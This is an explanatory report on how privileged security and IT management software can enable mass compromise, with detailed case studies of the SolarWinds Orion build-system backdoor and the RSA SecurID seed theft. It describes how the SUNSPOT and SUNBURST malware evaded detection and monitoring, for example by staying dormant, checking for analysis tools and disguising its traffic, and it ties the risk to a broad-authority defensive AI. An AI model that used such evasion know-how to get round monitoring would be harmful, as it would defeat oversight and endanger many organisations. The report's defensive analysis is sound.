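# Privileged Security and IT Management Software as a Path to Mass Compromise and Outage

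## What security and management software can do to the computers it serves

Security software protects computers from attack, and IT management software lets an organisation's technicians run them remotely. Both kinds of software can read a computer's files, stop its programs, install new ones and, in many cases, erase the machine. Organisations put these products on nearly every laptop and server they own, and one supplier may have thousands of such customers. An intruder who takes over one of these systems, or an error in the system itself, could therefore harm many computers at once.

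Five cases bear on this question: the theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login tokens (2011), the backdoor in SolarWinds Orion (2020), the ransomware attack through Kaseya VSA (2021), the CrowdStrike outage (2024) and the wiping of devices at the medical technology company Stryker (2026). AI has made the question more pressing. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that attackers already use AI agents against management software. A broad-authority defensive AI, meaning one with permission to inspect, block, change or shut down machines across many networks to defend them, would have the same sort of access as the products in these cases.

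### One company with 10,000 laptops

A hypothetical company has 10,000 laptops. Each is an endpoint, meaning a laptop, server, phone or other computer that an organisation protects or manages. The company uses endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on the laptops and can block programs or isolate a machine from the network. Its technicians also use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software to run commands, install programs and fix faults on many machines from one place. The two products are built in much the same way.

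Every laptop has a client program, which vendors call a "sensor" or "agent". It starts when the laptop does and usually has more control over the laptop than the employee using it. Administrators send commands to all the client programs from a management console, which is a central server or cloud service. An update channel carries new code and data from the supplier to the laptops. The system also relies on stored credentials. Administrators' accounts give access to the console, the console holds keys to other systems in the company, and the supplier keeps the secret key it uses to sign its programs. Anyone who copies one of these credentials can often do whatever its rightful holder can do until someone cancels it.

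To install a new version of the web browser on all the laptops, an administrator signs in to the console, selects the machines and chooses the installation job. The console checks that her account has permission and places the job in a queue. The client program on each laptop contacts the console every few minutes over an encrypted connection, confirms that the console is genuine, fetches the job, runs the installer and reports the result. Nobody at the laptops has to click anything. Products differ in the details, but the client program generally checks where a command comes from and cannot check whether the command is a good idea, so an order to erase the laptop goes through the same steps as the browser installation.

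An ordinary update starts at the supplier. Programmers there write source code, and a set of servers called the build system turns it into a new version of the client program. Through code signing, the supplier then adds a cryptographic mark that identifies who issued the program and lets a computer check whether anyone has changed it since. The client program on each laptop downloads the new version through the update channel, checks the signature and installs it. Some products let the company try a new version on a few machines first. The signature is good evidence that nobody changed the program between the supplier and the laptop, but it doesn't show what happened to the code before signing.

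Security suppliers also send detection content, data that specifies which behaviour the client program should look for, and they send it more often than code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how Falcon, the company's EDR product, receives this content. Detection engineers write matching criteria, a validation program checks them, and a file carries them from the cloud to the laptops, where one component of the client program compares them with activity on the machine. The supplier can therefore respond quickly to a new attack technique without changing the code on any laptop. CrowdStrike says that this content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but a highly privileged program reads the data and acts on it, so the distinction is less reassuring than it seems.

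### Why suppliers want so much access

Windows runs code in one of two modes. Applications run in user mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that each application has its own private range of memory addresses, so a crash in one doesn't harm the others or the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, and so do many drivers, which are programs that extend the kernel. All kernel-mode code shares a single range of addresses, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can damage data belonging to Windows or to another driver. A driver that crashes also crashes the whole computer.

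Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), which appeared eight days after the CrowdStrike outage, explains why other companies' security products run in the kernel. The most basic reason is visibility. Windows notifies a kernel driver whenever a process (a running program) starts and whenever a program creates, changes or deletes a file, and the driver can block the action. Some malicious software loads while the computer is still starting, before any user-mode application, and only a driver that loads equally early can catch it. Kernel drivers can also be faster, for example when they analyse heavy network traffic.

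An intruder's natural first move is to disable the security software, and suppliers also want their products to survive this when the intruder has administrator rights on the machine. Jeff Tang, an independent Windows consultant, told CIO Dive that security software running in user mode would have the same level of power as the malicious software it is trying to stop, so each could shut down the other. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, said in the same article that a kernel driver can examine a new process and end it before it does anything, whereas user-mode software learns of the process only afterwards, which may be too late if the process is short-lived.

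Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell security products with kernel drivers, so their explanations are partly a defence of their own designs. Tang and Yosifovich have less at stake and describe the same trade-off. How much of a product must run in the kernel is less settled. Microsoft recommends a small kernel component that collects data and enforces decisions. The rest, including managing updates and reading content, would run in user mode, where a failed program can restart. CrowdStrike says that it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, but that significant work remains before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft has since begun a project with security suppliers to build the missing Windows features. CIO Dive found that the project was still in its early stages, and Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, which takes part, thought the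 most likely result was a mixture of kernel-mode and user-mode software.

Management software needs a different sort of access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023) defines remote monitoring and management (RMM) software as software that monitors a machine's health and allows unattended changes to its security settings, installed applications and local accounts. A company with 10,000 laptops, many of them in people's homes, needs to make changes unattended because a technician cannot visit each one to install a security fix. The company also wants to be able to erase a laptop at once if an employee loses it.

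These actions don't require a kernel driver. Administrator rights are enough to install a program or delete an account, and Windows itself provides the means to reset a machine. Moving security products out of the kernel would therefore make crashes less serious, but it would not stop an intruder who sends valid commands from the console. Such an intruder may not need malicious software. CISA notes that remote access tools appeal to attackers partly because their use does not always trigger security products, which is unsurprising because technicians routinely use them for the same tasks.

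### Authority and reach

Security and management software can be powerful in two ways. Its authority is what it may do on each machine it controls, and its reach is how many machines or organisations one of its actions or faults can affect. A repair tool on a technician's USB stick may have complete authority over a laptop, but it reaches only the laptop it is plugged into. A service that sets the desktop background on all 10,000 of a company's laptops has wide reach but very little authority. EDR and RMM products combine high authority with wide reach.

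The combination increases the speed of an attack as well as the damage. A malicious technician erasing the company's 10,000 laptops by hand, at ten minutes each, would need more than 200 eight-hour working days, and his colleagues would presumably stop him on the first day. He could instead erase them all with one command from the console, and many of the laptops might carry it out before anyone understood what was happening.

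Companies further up the supply chain can reach more computers. The company's own administrator reaches 10,000 laptops. Many smaller firms have no such administrator and hire a managed service provider (MSP), a company that runs the computers of many client organisations, usually with RMM software. CISA cites a 2022 estimate that about 90% of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States rely on MSPs to some extent. A technician at an MSP may reach hundreds of firms, and the supplier of the RMM software may reach hundreds of MSPs. CISA called this a systemic risk because an attacker who exploits one RMM product can get into MSPs' servers and, through them, the networks of thousands of small businesses. Unrelated businesses, such as a bakery and a dental practice, can then lose their computers in the same hour. This is a shared failure, in which one cause makes many users of the same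 product fail together.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017, a set of lecture slides for a computer security course). Saltzer and Schroeder said its main benefit was limiting the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle covers mistakes as well as attacks. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

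Least privilege can only partly restrain these products. Software that stops hostile programs before they act needs extensive privileges, so a supplier can follow the rule faithfully and still be able to halt every machine. The rule is more useful for removing privileges that a job doesn't require. A help-desk employee who resets two or three laptops a week does not need an account that can erase all 10,000, so the rule has to limit which machines an account can touch and how many at a time, as well as what it can do to them. Excess privileges are evidently still common enough to worry about. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reported that, after the attack, CISA and Microsoft urged organisations to give console administrators only the minimum permissions for their daily work.

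### Four points of failure

On the way from the supplier to the laptop there are four points at which the five cases went wrong.

The supplier's build system is the earliest point at which an intruder can tamper with an update. If someone alters the code there, the supplier signs the altered program with its genuine signature, and customers' laptops install it like any other update.

The supplier's secrets include its signing keys. Some suppliers make login tokens, small devices that display a changing code for employees to enter when they sign in. Their secrets also include the tokens' seeds, the secret numbers from which the tokens compute those codes. A thief who has a token's seed can compute its codes without access to the token or the customer's computers.

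An intruder may get into the management console with a stolen administrator account or through a flaw in the console's software. Either way, the client programs carry out the intruder's commands as they would an administrator's.

A supplier can send out a faulty update by mistake, with no intruder involved, and the update channel delivers it as quickly as it would a sound one.

The table groups the cases by point of failure. The CrowdStrike figure comes from CIO Dive, and the conservative Stryker figure comes from Cybersecurity Dive. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* quoted the attackers' claim of over 200,000 systems, but the attackers had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

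| Year | Product | Point of failure | Rough reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | RSA SecurID (login tokens) | Supplier's secrets | Potentially, organisations worldwide that used the tokens |
| 2020 | SolarWinds Orion (network management) | Supplier's build system | Thousands of organisations |
| 2021 | Kaseya VSA (RMM) | Management console | Dozens of MSPs and, through them, hundreds of client firms or more |
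| 2024 | CrowdStrike Falcon (EDR) | Honest error in an update | More than 8 million machines |
| 2026 | Microsoft Intune (device management), at Stryker | Management console | Thousands of devices at one company |

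## SolarWinds Orion: a backdoor delivered as a signed update

Orion is a network management product from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Organisations install it on their own servers to see which routers, switches and computers are working, how busy they are and where faults lie. US federal agencies widely used it to monitor network activity and manage network devices, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor, a secret means of controlling a computer from outside, in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed those updates, and thousands of customers downloaded them. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

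### What an Orion server could see and log in to

Network monitoring software needs a list of the equipment on the network and working logins for much of it. An intruder who controls an Orion server can therefore get a map of the organisation's network and a store of passwords. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020), which uses the company's name for the backdoor, mentions a script that copied passwords from Orion's database along with information about the machine.

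Orion's power is less obvious than that of an EDR product, which acts through a client program on every laptop. Orion can do much of its work from a central server that logs in to other machines over the network. The server routinely contacts many machines, so an intruder who uses it to explore the network doesn't stand out much.

### Almost two years inside SolarWinds

Investigators never established how the attackers got into SolarWinds, and accounts differ on when. In January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) repeated that date in April, while the investigation was still going on. In written answers to the Senate that August, SolarWinds (2021) said its investigators had found unauthorised access as early as January 2019, and GAO's 2022 report uses the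 earlier date.

January 2019 is the better supported of the two dates, but the attackers may have arrived earlier, since SolarWinds no longer had the data to show what happened before then. Investigators narrowed the attackers' way in to three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or phishing or a similar trick that captured an employee's password.

In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could get their own code into an Orion release, apparently by adding empty classes, which are units of code that do nothing. They had a working version of their tampering tool on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds signed one of the backdoored files on 24 March, and affected releases continued until June, when the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, possibly because they had enough victims by then. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate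 second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they had been working by hand inside selected customers' networks since May.

The security company FireEye, one of the victims, detected an intrusion in November 2020. On 11 December the FBI called SolarWinds' vice president of security architecture to say the company would hear about an issue later. That evening the FBI sent a request to preserve records to SolarWinds' general fax line. According to published reports cited in CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, FireEye told SolarWinds about the tampered updates on 11 December, but SolarWinds says it learned of the attack on 12 December. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, and CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the same day.

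### How the attackers changed one file during the build

SolarWinds' programmers kept Orion's source code in a repository, a store that records each change to the code. The attackers did not touch it. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they altered the code only in the automated build system, after the programmers had finished with it. For this they wrote SUNSPOT, an implant, meaning a malicious program that stays hidden on a machine. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, which came out of the company's work for SolarWinds on the investigation, reconstructs what the implant did on the build server:

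1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did. Every second, it searched the running programs for the Microsoft tool that controls the compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run.
2. When it found the tool, it read from memory the instructions that SolarWinds' system had given it, to check whether the product under construction was Orion. It left other products alone.
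3. It compared one of Orion's source files with a fingerprint of the version the attackers expected. If they matched, it saved a copy of the original and put the attackers' version in its place under the same name.
4. The compiler read the altered file and the build finished normally, with the backdoor inside.
5. SUNSPOT waited for the build tool to close, put the original file back and deleted the spare copy.

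A programmer who opened the file the next morning would have found nothing wrong with it.

The attackers put most of their effort into avoiding a failed build, which would have led SolarWinds' programmers to look for the cause. SUNSPOT checked the fingerprint first for this reason. The attackers also suppressed any compiler warnings their code might have produced. They could signal SUNSPOT to finish its current job before stopping, since killing it partway through might have left a file half-altered.

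Little of this was specific to Orion. The attackers needed to know where one file was and what it contained, and they could have learned the same about another supplier's product. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, warned that other companies might have similar processes in their development systems (Krebs on Security, 2021). SolarWinds had an interest in describing its failure as an industry-wide problem, but Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, made a similar point to the Senate in February 2021. He said that an attack on the build process was more portable than one on the source code (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022).

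### Why the signature was genuine

SolarWinds signed the backdoored program as it signed every release, so the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. Keeping the key in a dedicated hardware device would not have stopped them, because SolarWinds' release process would still have used the device to sign the program. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because nobody had changed the file after SolarWinds signed it.

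The signature helped the attackers. According to Microsoft's analysis of the altered file, a signed file can more easily perform privileged actions and avoid notice.

Code review would also have missed the backdoor, because the code in the repository was clean. Senator Ron Wyden asked SolarWinds whether product certification would have caught it. SolarWinds replied that it had not submitted the three affected versions for testing under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. Each evaluation can take up to a year, so only some versions go through it. SolarWinds did not believe that the scheme's tests, at the level it used, would have found the backdoor anyway. It couldn't say whether the Defense Department's separate tests would have, because it did not know their details.

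SolarWinds lacked a check that the finished program matched the source code. One such check is to build the same source code on two separate systems and compare the results. A server infected with SUNSPOT would have produced a copy of Orion with almost 4,000 extra lines of code that a clean server's copy lacked. Engineers could have noticed the difference without knowing what a backdoor looks like. The comparison might even have exposed the October 2019 test, five months before the first backdoored release, because empty classes also change the finished program.

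SolarWinds says it now builds its software in three environments with separate user credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack in each one.

The method has some demanding conditions:

- Two honest builds have to match, and often they don't, because compilers tend to write things like the time and the folder name into the program. The supplier has to remove such differences first or its staff will learn to ignore the alarms.
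- The comparison has to finish before the supplier signs and releases anything.
- The build systems have to be truly separate. The attackers had been inside SolarWinds for at least nine months before their first test and had stolen credentials, so they could perhaps have reached a second build server that accepted the same logins.
- The source code has to be clean. If an intruder or a dishonest employee puts a backdoor into the repository, every system builds the same backdoor and the comparison finds no difference.

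SolarWinds does not report testing its new arrangement against an attack. But the attackers had to place an implant on a build server to get this backdoor into Orion, and the comparison with a clean server targets that step.

### What SUNBURST did on a customer's server

FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST. Customers received it in a routine update. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes how they logged in to a SolarWinds website, typed a password and waited for the update to arrive on their servers. Orion then loaded the altered file and ran the backdoor alongside one of its routine background tasks, so the product kept working.

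FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) found that SUNBURST stayed inactive until its file had been on the server for 12 to 14 days, with the exact period chosen at random. A cautious customer who tested the update on a spare server for a week would have seen nothing suspicious. This is one reason a staged rollout, in which an update goes to a small group first, protects less well against a hidden backdoor than against an accidental defect.

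After the wait, SUNBURST ran only if the machine belonged to an organisation's centrally managed Windows network and the network's name did not suggest SolarWinds itself or a test system. It also looked for malware analysis tools and certain security products. If it found an analysis tool, it did nothing and tried again later. It could disable some security services by changing their startup settings, and then it waited before trying again.

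SUNBURST first contacted the attackers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the names of websites and servers into network addresses. It looked up a name under an internet domain that the attackers controlled. That name contained an identifier for the machine and an encoded form of the victim's network name, so the attackers knew whose server they had reached before they sent it any commands. Some of their replies shut the backdoor down permanently, and others directed it to a second server for commands.

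The traffic to this second server resembled data from the Orion Improvement Program, a feature through which Orion communicates with SolarWinds. The server sent back commands scattered through what looked like an ordinary technical file, and SUNBURST stored its data in one of Orion's own settings files. The attackers could use SUNBURST to run programs, copy and delete files, change settings and restart the machine.

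The attackers exploited the backdoor on very few of the servers they could reach. Microsoft examined machines with the backdoored file and found that most had made the first DNS contact and done little else. On a handful, in May and June 2020, the attackers installed a second tool, a customised version of Cobalt Strike, which security testers use to imitate attacks. They had an unrelated Windows program start this tool so that a defender who discovered Cobalt Strike would not be led directly to the Orion backdoor, which they valued more.

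The attackers also gave the second tool a different file name, folder and command server on each machine. Security companies often publish such details so that a discovery at one organisation protects others, but here the details from one machine were little help in finding the tool on the next.

Once inside a network, the attackers relied more on stolen logins than on malicious software. CISA found that they abused identity management systems to reach email and other data, including data in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud service. FireEye observed that they removed their backdoors once they had a legitimate means of remote access. An organisation that only deleted Orion in December might therefore have left the intruders in its network.

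### From 18,000 downloads to nine agencies

The figures for the attack count three different things, and press reports have sometimes mixed them up.

| Who is counted | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who downloaded an affected version of Orion | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds, from its download records |
| Customers whom the attackers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, from a sample of DNS data |
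| US federal agencies that the attackers compromised | 9 | Anne Neuberger of the White House, from the government's investigation up to February 2021 |

In its May 2021 update, SolarWinds explained why the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of the estimated 18,000 customers who had downloaded the backdoor. Some customers never installed the update. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Of the rest, DNS data indicated that only a very small proportion communicated with the attackers' command server. If both estimates are about right, the attackers exploited at most about one in 180 of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

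In February 2021 Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, said that the attackers had compromised nine agencies and about 100 private companies, as Fox (2021) reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. Her count is slightly larger than SolarWinds' figure, even without the agencies. It may be larger because it includes organisations that the same attackers entered by another route. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that investigators had found additional victims who did not use SolarWinds' products.

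SolarWinds had a commercial interest in a low number, and it based its estimate on a sample. But Microsoft saw the same steep drop in its own data, and CISA also concluded that the attackers had moved into far fewer networks than the nearly 18,000 it considered exposed. The exact number is uncertain but was probably around 100.

Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network were likely to be compromised too, according to HSToday's *Neuberger Private Sector Partnership Core in Fixing SolarWinds Hack Building Better Defenses*. Many of the affected companies were technology suppliers, and the attackers might use their products to reach more victims. Krebs reported second-stage malware on networks at the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments, among others.

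The number stayed near 100 mainly because the attackers limited it. They were spies, and each extra victim increased the risk of detection. Warner pointed out that they had access to thousands of companies and could have done far more destructive things. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, agreed that a disruptive operation on this scale could have caused mass chaos, but said the evidence so far pointed to intelligence gathering. The thousands of organisations that installed the update matter at least as much in judging the risk of a product like Orion as the hundred or so the attackers chose, because a different attacker might have exploited them all.

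### How FireEye found the intrusion and others missed it

FireEye's business is investigating break-ins, and Mandia told the senators that it had responded to more than 1,000 in 2020. When it detected the intrusion into its own network, it assigned almost 100 people to investigate, nearly all of them with long experience of such work, and they discovered the tampered Orion updates. Very few of SolarWinds' customers could have done the same. Warner wondered whether everyone would still have been unaware of the compromise if FireEye had not found the intrusion and chosen to announce it.

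After SUNBURST was discovered, SolarWinds identified two earlier customer support requests that it thought might be connected to it. SolarWinds had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The other request came in November 2020, and SolarWinds missed the backdoor then too.

Orion's traffic escaped attention because defenders expected an Orion server to contact many machines and exchange data with SolarWinds. The product was signed and came from a known supplier, and SUNBURST's messages looked like Orion's own. (Suppliers of management software sometimes tell customers to exempt it from antivirus scans, a practice that mattered in the attack on Kaseya.) When the attackers logged in remotely with stolen accounts, they mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country, and they gave their machines names that matched those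 of the victim's machines.

EINSTEIN, a federal system that inspected traffic at the edge of agencies' networks, missed the attack. In a June 2021 letter to Wyden, CISA (2021) explained that the system compared traffic with known signs of malicious activity, and nobody yet knew the signs of this attack. Some commercial tools look for unusual behaviour instead, but CISA knew of no government agency or private company that had successfully deployed one that would have detected or prevented the attack.

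EINSTEIN became useful once investigators had found signs of the intrusion, because CISA could then search its traffic records for agencies that might have been compromised. Such searches are possible only if the records have been kept. The GAO found that agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence they could collect. It also found that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. SolarWinds had a similar gap in its records, so nobody can say when the intrusion began.

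### Would a firewall have stopped it?

SUNBURST needed internet access to receive commands, and a firewall, which controls traffic into and out of a network, can block that access. Wyden asked CISA about this defense. Ramakrishna had told the senator's office that Orion servers did not need to connect to unknown servers on the internet, and that even connecting to SolarWinds' own site had only limited benefits.

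CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections to the internet "would have neutralized the malware". Some victims had such a firewall, and CISA found that it blocked the backdoor's attempts to connect and that no further intrusion followed. But CISA added that this would not work against every type of intrusion and might not be feasible for some agencies. It also thought it impractical to order agencies to adopt specific settings on a broad scale. Security practitioners told SC Magazine that blocking outgoing traffic would not by itself have protected organisations, and that it would require many individual firewall rules.

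The evidence that the measure works against this backdoor is strong. CISA saw it work, and SolarWinds says SUNBURST could not have affected servers without internet access. The practical objection is also weaker for an Orion server than for an office laptop, because SolarWinds said the server could do without most of these connections. A customer could have allowed connections to a few named addresses and blocked the rest.

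Blocking internet access could protect a server from SUNBURST only because the malware needed outside orders to do harm. Its makers designed it that way so they could choose their victims. An attacker who wanted to cause destruction could have written an update that erased the server on a set date, or used the passwords in Orion's database to attack the machines around it. Such an update would work without internet access. A firewall around the Orion server could still have limited which other machines it reached, but Orion has to connect to the machines it monitors.

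### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of fraud and internal control failures (The Hacker News, *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case After Years*, 2025). The SEC alleged that the company had overstated its cybersecurity practices to investors and had understated or failed to disclose risks it knew about.

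A judge dismissed the lesser claims in 2024 and left only claims of fraud, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. On 2 July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed a settlement in principle and planned to file it by September. Instead, on 20 November 2025, they asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. NYU Law records that the court approved the request.

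*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC's official notice, states only that the commission dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The remaining fraud claims never went to trial, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled investors about its security.

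## RSA SecurID: one supplier's secrets behind many organisations' logins

In March 2011, intruders broke into RSA, an American security company, and copied data about SecurID, the login token that banks, defence contractors and government agencies relied on to check who was logging in. The data apparently included the tokens' secret seeds. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who had to alter a product and wait for customers to install it, the intruders changed nothing that RSA's customers used.

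Someone who could imitate an employee's SecurID token had part of what they needed to log in as that employee, with all of the employee's access, even though SecurID itself could not run programs or delete files on anyone's laptop.

### How the token and the server get the same code

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described the token in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). A tamper-resistant case holds a display, a clock, the seed and a hash function, which is a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards. A login works like this:

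1. The employee's token and her company's login server hold the same seed. The server also has a record of which token belongs to her.
2. Every 30 to 60 seconds, the token puts the seed and the current time into the function and displays the result as a short code.
3. She types her username, the code and a PIN, a short password that she has memorised.
4. The server finds the seed of her token, does the same calculation and compares the two codes. It also checks the PIN.

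The codes look random, but Ullrich (2011) pointed out in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens* that they can't be, because the server has to know what the token is displaying. Strictly speaking, a correct code shows that someone knows the seed and the function, whether or not they have the token. SecureWorks, a security company that Sophos later bought, made this point soon after the theft in its analysis, *RSA compromise*.

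A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so if the server locks the account after three wrong attempts, an intruder has a three in a million chance of guessing correctly. An intruder with the seed can calculate the correct code by putting the seed and the time into the function, and can do the same for the next code a minute later. The server cannot distinguish these codes from the employee's because they are identical.

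The seed is too long to guess. Sophos gives its length as 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds. The function does not need to be secret, and many of RSA's partners knew it, so the system's security depended on keeping the seeds secret.

### What a thief with the seeds still needs

RSA told customers that an attacker would need several pieces of information and that RSA never held some of them, according to a note quoted by Rich (2011), in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*. Besides the seeds, the attacker needs:

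- the employee's username
- her PIN, unless the company has chosen not to use PINs
- a way to tell which of the stolen seeds is in her token.

A malicious program that records what she types could supply all of this. It captures her username and PIN directly. To identify her token, the thief calculates the code each stolen seed would have produced when she typed hers and looks for a match. With 40 million seeds and a million possible codes, about 40 seeds would match one code by chance. A second code from a different minute would almost always leave only one seed. If the thief also knew which 10,000 tokens her company had bought, a single code would usually be enough.

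Without such a program, the thief has to guess the PIN. A four-digit PIN and a six-digit code together have ten billion combinations. A thief who can compute the code has only 10,000 PINs to try, so a longer PIN and a limit on wrong attempts become much more important.

### Why RSA kept copies of the seeds

RSA made the tokens, and each customer needed the matching seeds for its own server. According to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which draws on interviews with former RSA executives after their ten-year nondisclosure agreements expired, RSA stored the seeds on a server called the "seed warehouse". Every 15 minutes, another server collected some of them for RSA to encrypt, write to a CD and give to a customer. RSA kept its own copy in case the customer's server or CD failed. Without its seeds, a company could not check anyone's code, so its employees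 could not log in.

But the backup also exposed many more customers to a single theft. An intruder in one customer's server could steal only that customer's seeds, whereas the warehouse held seeds for customers all over the world. SiliconANGLE (2011) put the number of tokens at about 40 million, in 30,000 organisations. Even a customer whose own server was secure could lose the protection of its tokens through a break-in at RSA. It couldn't fix the tokens with a software update, because the old seeds were sealed inside them.

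Before the details were known, Bellovin wrote that a supplier should store such backups offline and encrypted, with strong physical protection. He found it hard to imagine that RSA did not understand this, and thought a flaw in its administrative software was a likelier explanation for the breach. RSA executives told WIRED that an "air gap" protected the manufacturing network, meaning it was not connected to any machine on the internet. But Todd Leetham, an analyst on RSA's incident response team, said the server that collected the seeds was on RSA's internet-connected network. A firewall blocked every other connection to the warehouse, but an intruder who controlled that server could get through.

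### From a phishing email to the seeds

In early March 2011, an RSA employee in Australia opened a spreadsheet attached to an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan". The email was not very convincing. According to Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack*, it claimed to come from the "web master" of a recruitment site and contained one line asking the reader to open the file. The spreadsheet looked blank except for an "X" in the first cell, but it contained a hidden attack that used a flaw in Adobe Flash, which had no fix at the time, to install a common program for controlling a computer remotely. Timo Hirvonen of the security company F-Secure told WIRED that the attack would have failed on a newer version of Windows or Office, or if the employee had lacked permission to install programs.

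The intruders copied passwords from the computer's memory, used them to log in to other machines and repeated the process until they had administrator accounts. Several RSA executives came to believe that two groups were in the network at once, one much more skilled than the other. WIRED attributes the theft to hackers working for China's military.

On 8 March an administrator noticed that someone had used an employee's account from an unfamiliar PC. Within days, RSA's investigators could often shut off a system a minute or two after the intruders tried to enter it, but they were too late to save the seeds. Leetham found thousands of requests per second to the warehouse, which normally received one connection every 15 minutes. Over nine hours the intruders had copied the seeds and sent them to a hacked server at a hosting company. Leetham found the password for that server in the logs, signed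 in and tried to delete the stolen file, but the intruders had just removed it.

RSA did better at detecting its attack than SolarWinds, which learned of its backdoor from a customer. Coviello (2011), RSA's executive chairman, stressed in his *Written Testimony* to Congress that the company had discovered the attack in progress. He cited a Verizon study in which outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of breaches. But the theft took only nine hours. Limiting how many seeds the warehouse released per hour would probably have given the investigators more time, and the business needed only a batch every 15 minutes.

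That night Bill Duane, a senior RSA engineer, unplugged much of the company's network, including the systems for customer orders. He hoped to keep the intruders away from the records that matched seeds to customers. Some employees told WIRED that the seeds were encrypted and that the shutdown was also meant to protect the decryption key.

### What RSA told its customers

RSA announced the breach on 17 March. It wrote in its open letter that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. RSA was confident that this information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on customers, but said the information could weaken SecurID's protection "as part of a broader attack". The letter did not mention seeds. RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* urged customers to enforce strong PINs, limit administrators' privileges and watch for changes in users' access rights. WIRED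 reports that nearly 90 employees then spent weeks phoning customers.

The statement about direct attacks was defensible, since a thief would still have needed a PIN and other information, but it left customers unsure whether the codes on their tokens still protected them. Rich inferred from the advice about PINs that RSA had lost token records, and he argued that saying so could only help customers because only the thieves had the data. He was probably right for most customers. One possible reason for silence was that the thieves may not have known which customers the seeds belonged to, and a full account might have helped them find out. When a reporter asked whether the intruders could copy tokens, an RSA spokeswoman said the company had not commented on that "and probably never will", according to Security Braindump's *Overdue rant RSA compromise* (2011).

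RSA gave a fuller account in June, after an attack on Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) reprints the letter in which Coviello wrote that RSA had confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information stolen from the company. He insisted that the attack did not reveal a new vulnerability in SecurID technology. This was true in a narrow sense, because the tokens and the function worked as designed. The weakness was in how RSA stored the seeds, and customers relied on that storage as much as on the tokens.

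### What is known about the attacks on defence contractors

Lockheed Martin (2011) announced on 28 May that it had detected a "significant and tenacious attack" on its network a week earlier. It said it had noticed the attack almost immediately and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. News reports soon named two other contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman. A leaked memo suggested that attackers had used inside information on SecurID against L-3. Northrop Grumman had suspended remote access to its network, which could have been a response to an attack or just a precaution.

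| Claim | Who made it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders attacked Lockheed's network in May 2011 | Lockheed | Confirmed |
| They used information stolen from RSA | RSA in June 2011, and Lockheed | Confirmed at the time, but former RSA executives now dispute it |
| They took no sensitive data from Lockheed | Lockheed | Rests on Lockheed's own investigation |
| Attackers used SecurID information against L-3 | Press, from a leaked memo | Reported only |
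| Attackers targeted Northrop Grumman in the same way | Press | Reported only |

In October 2011 Coviello told Congress that RSA knew of only one case in which its stolen information appeared to have played a part. Ten years later he told WIRED that he did not think the Lockheed attack "was related to us at all". Duane and two other former executives agreed that nobody had ever confirmed the theft of a complete, usable set of seeds or of the accompanying customer list.

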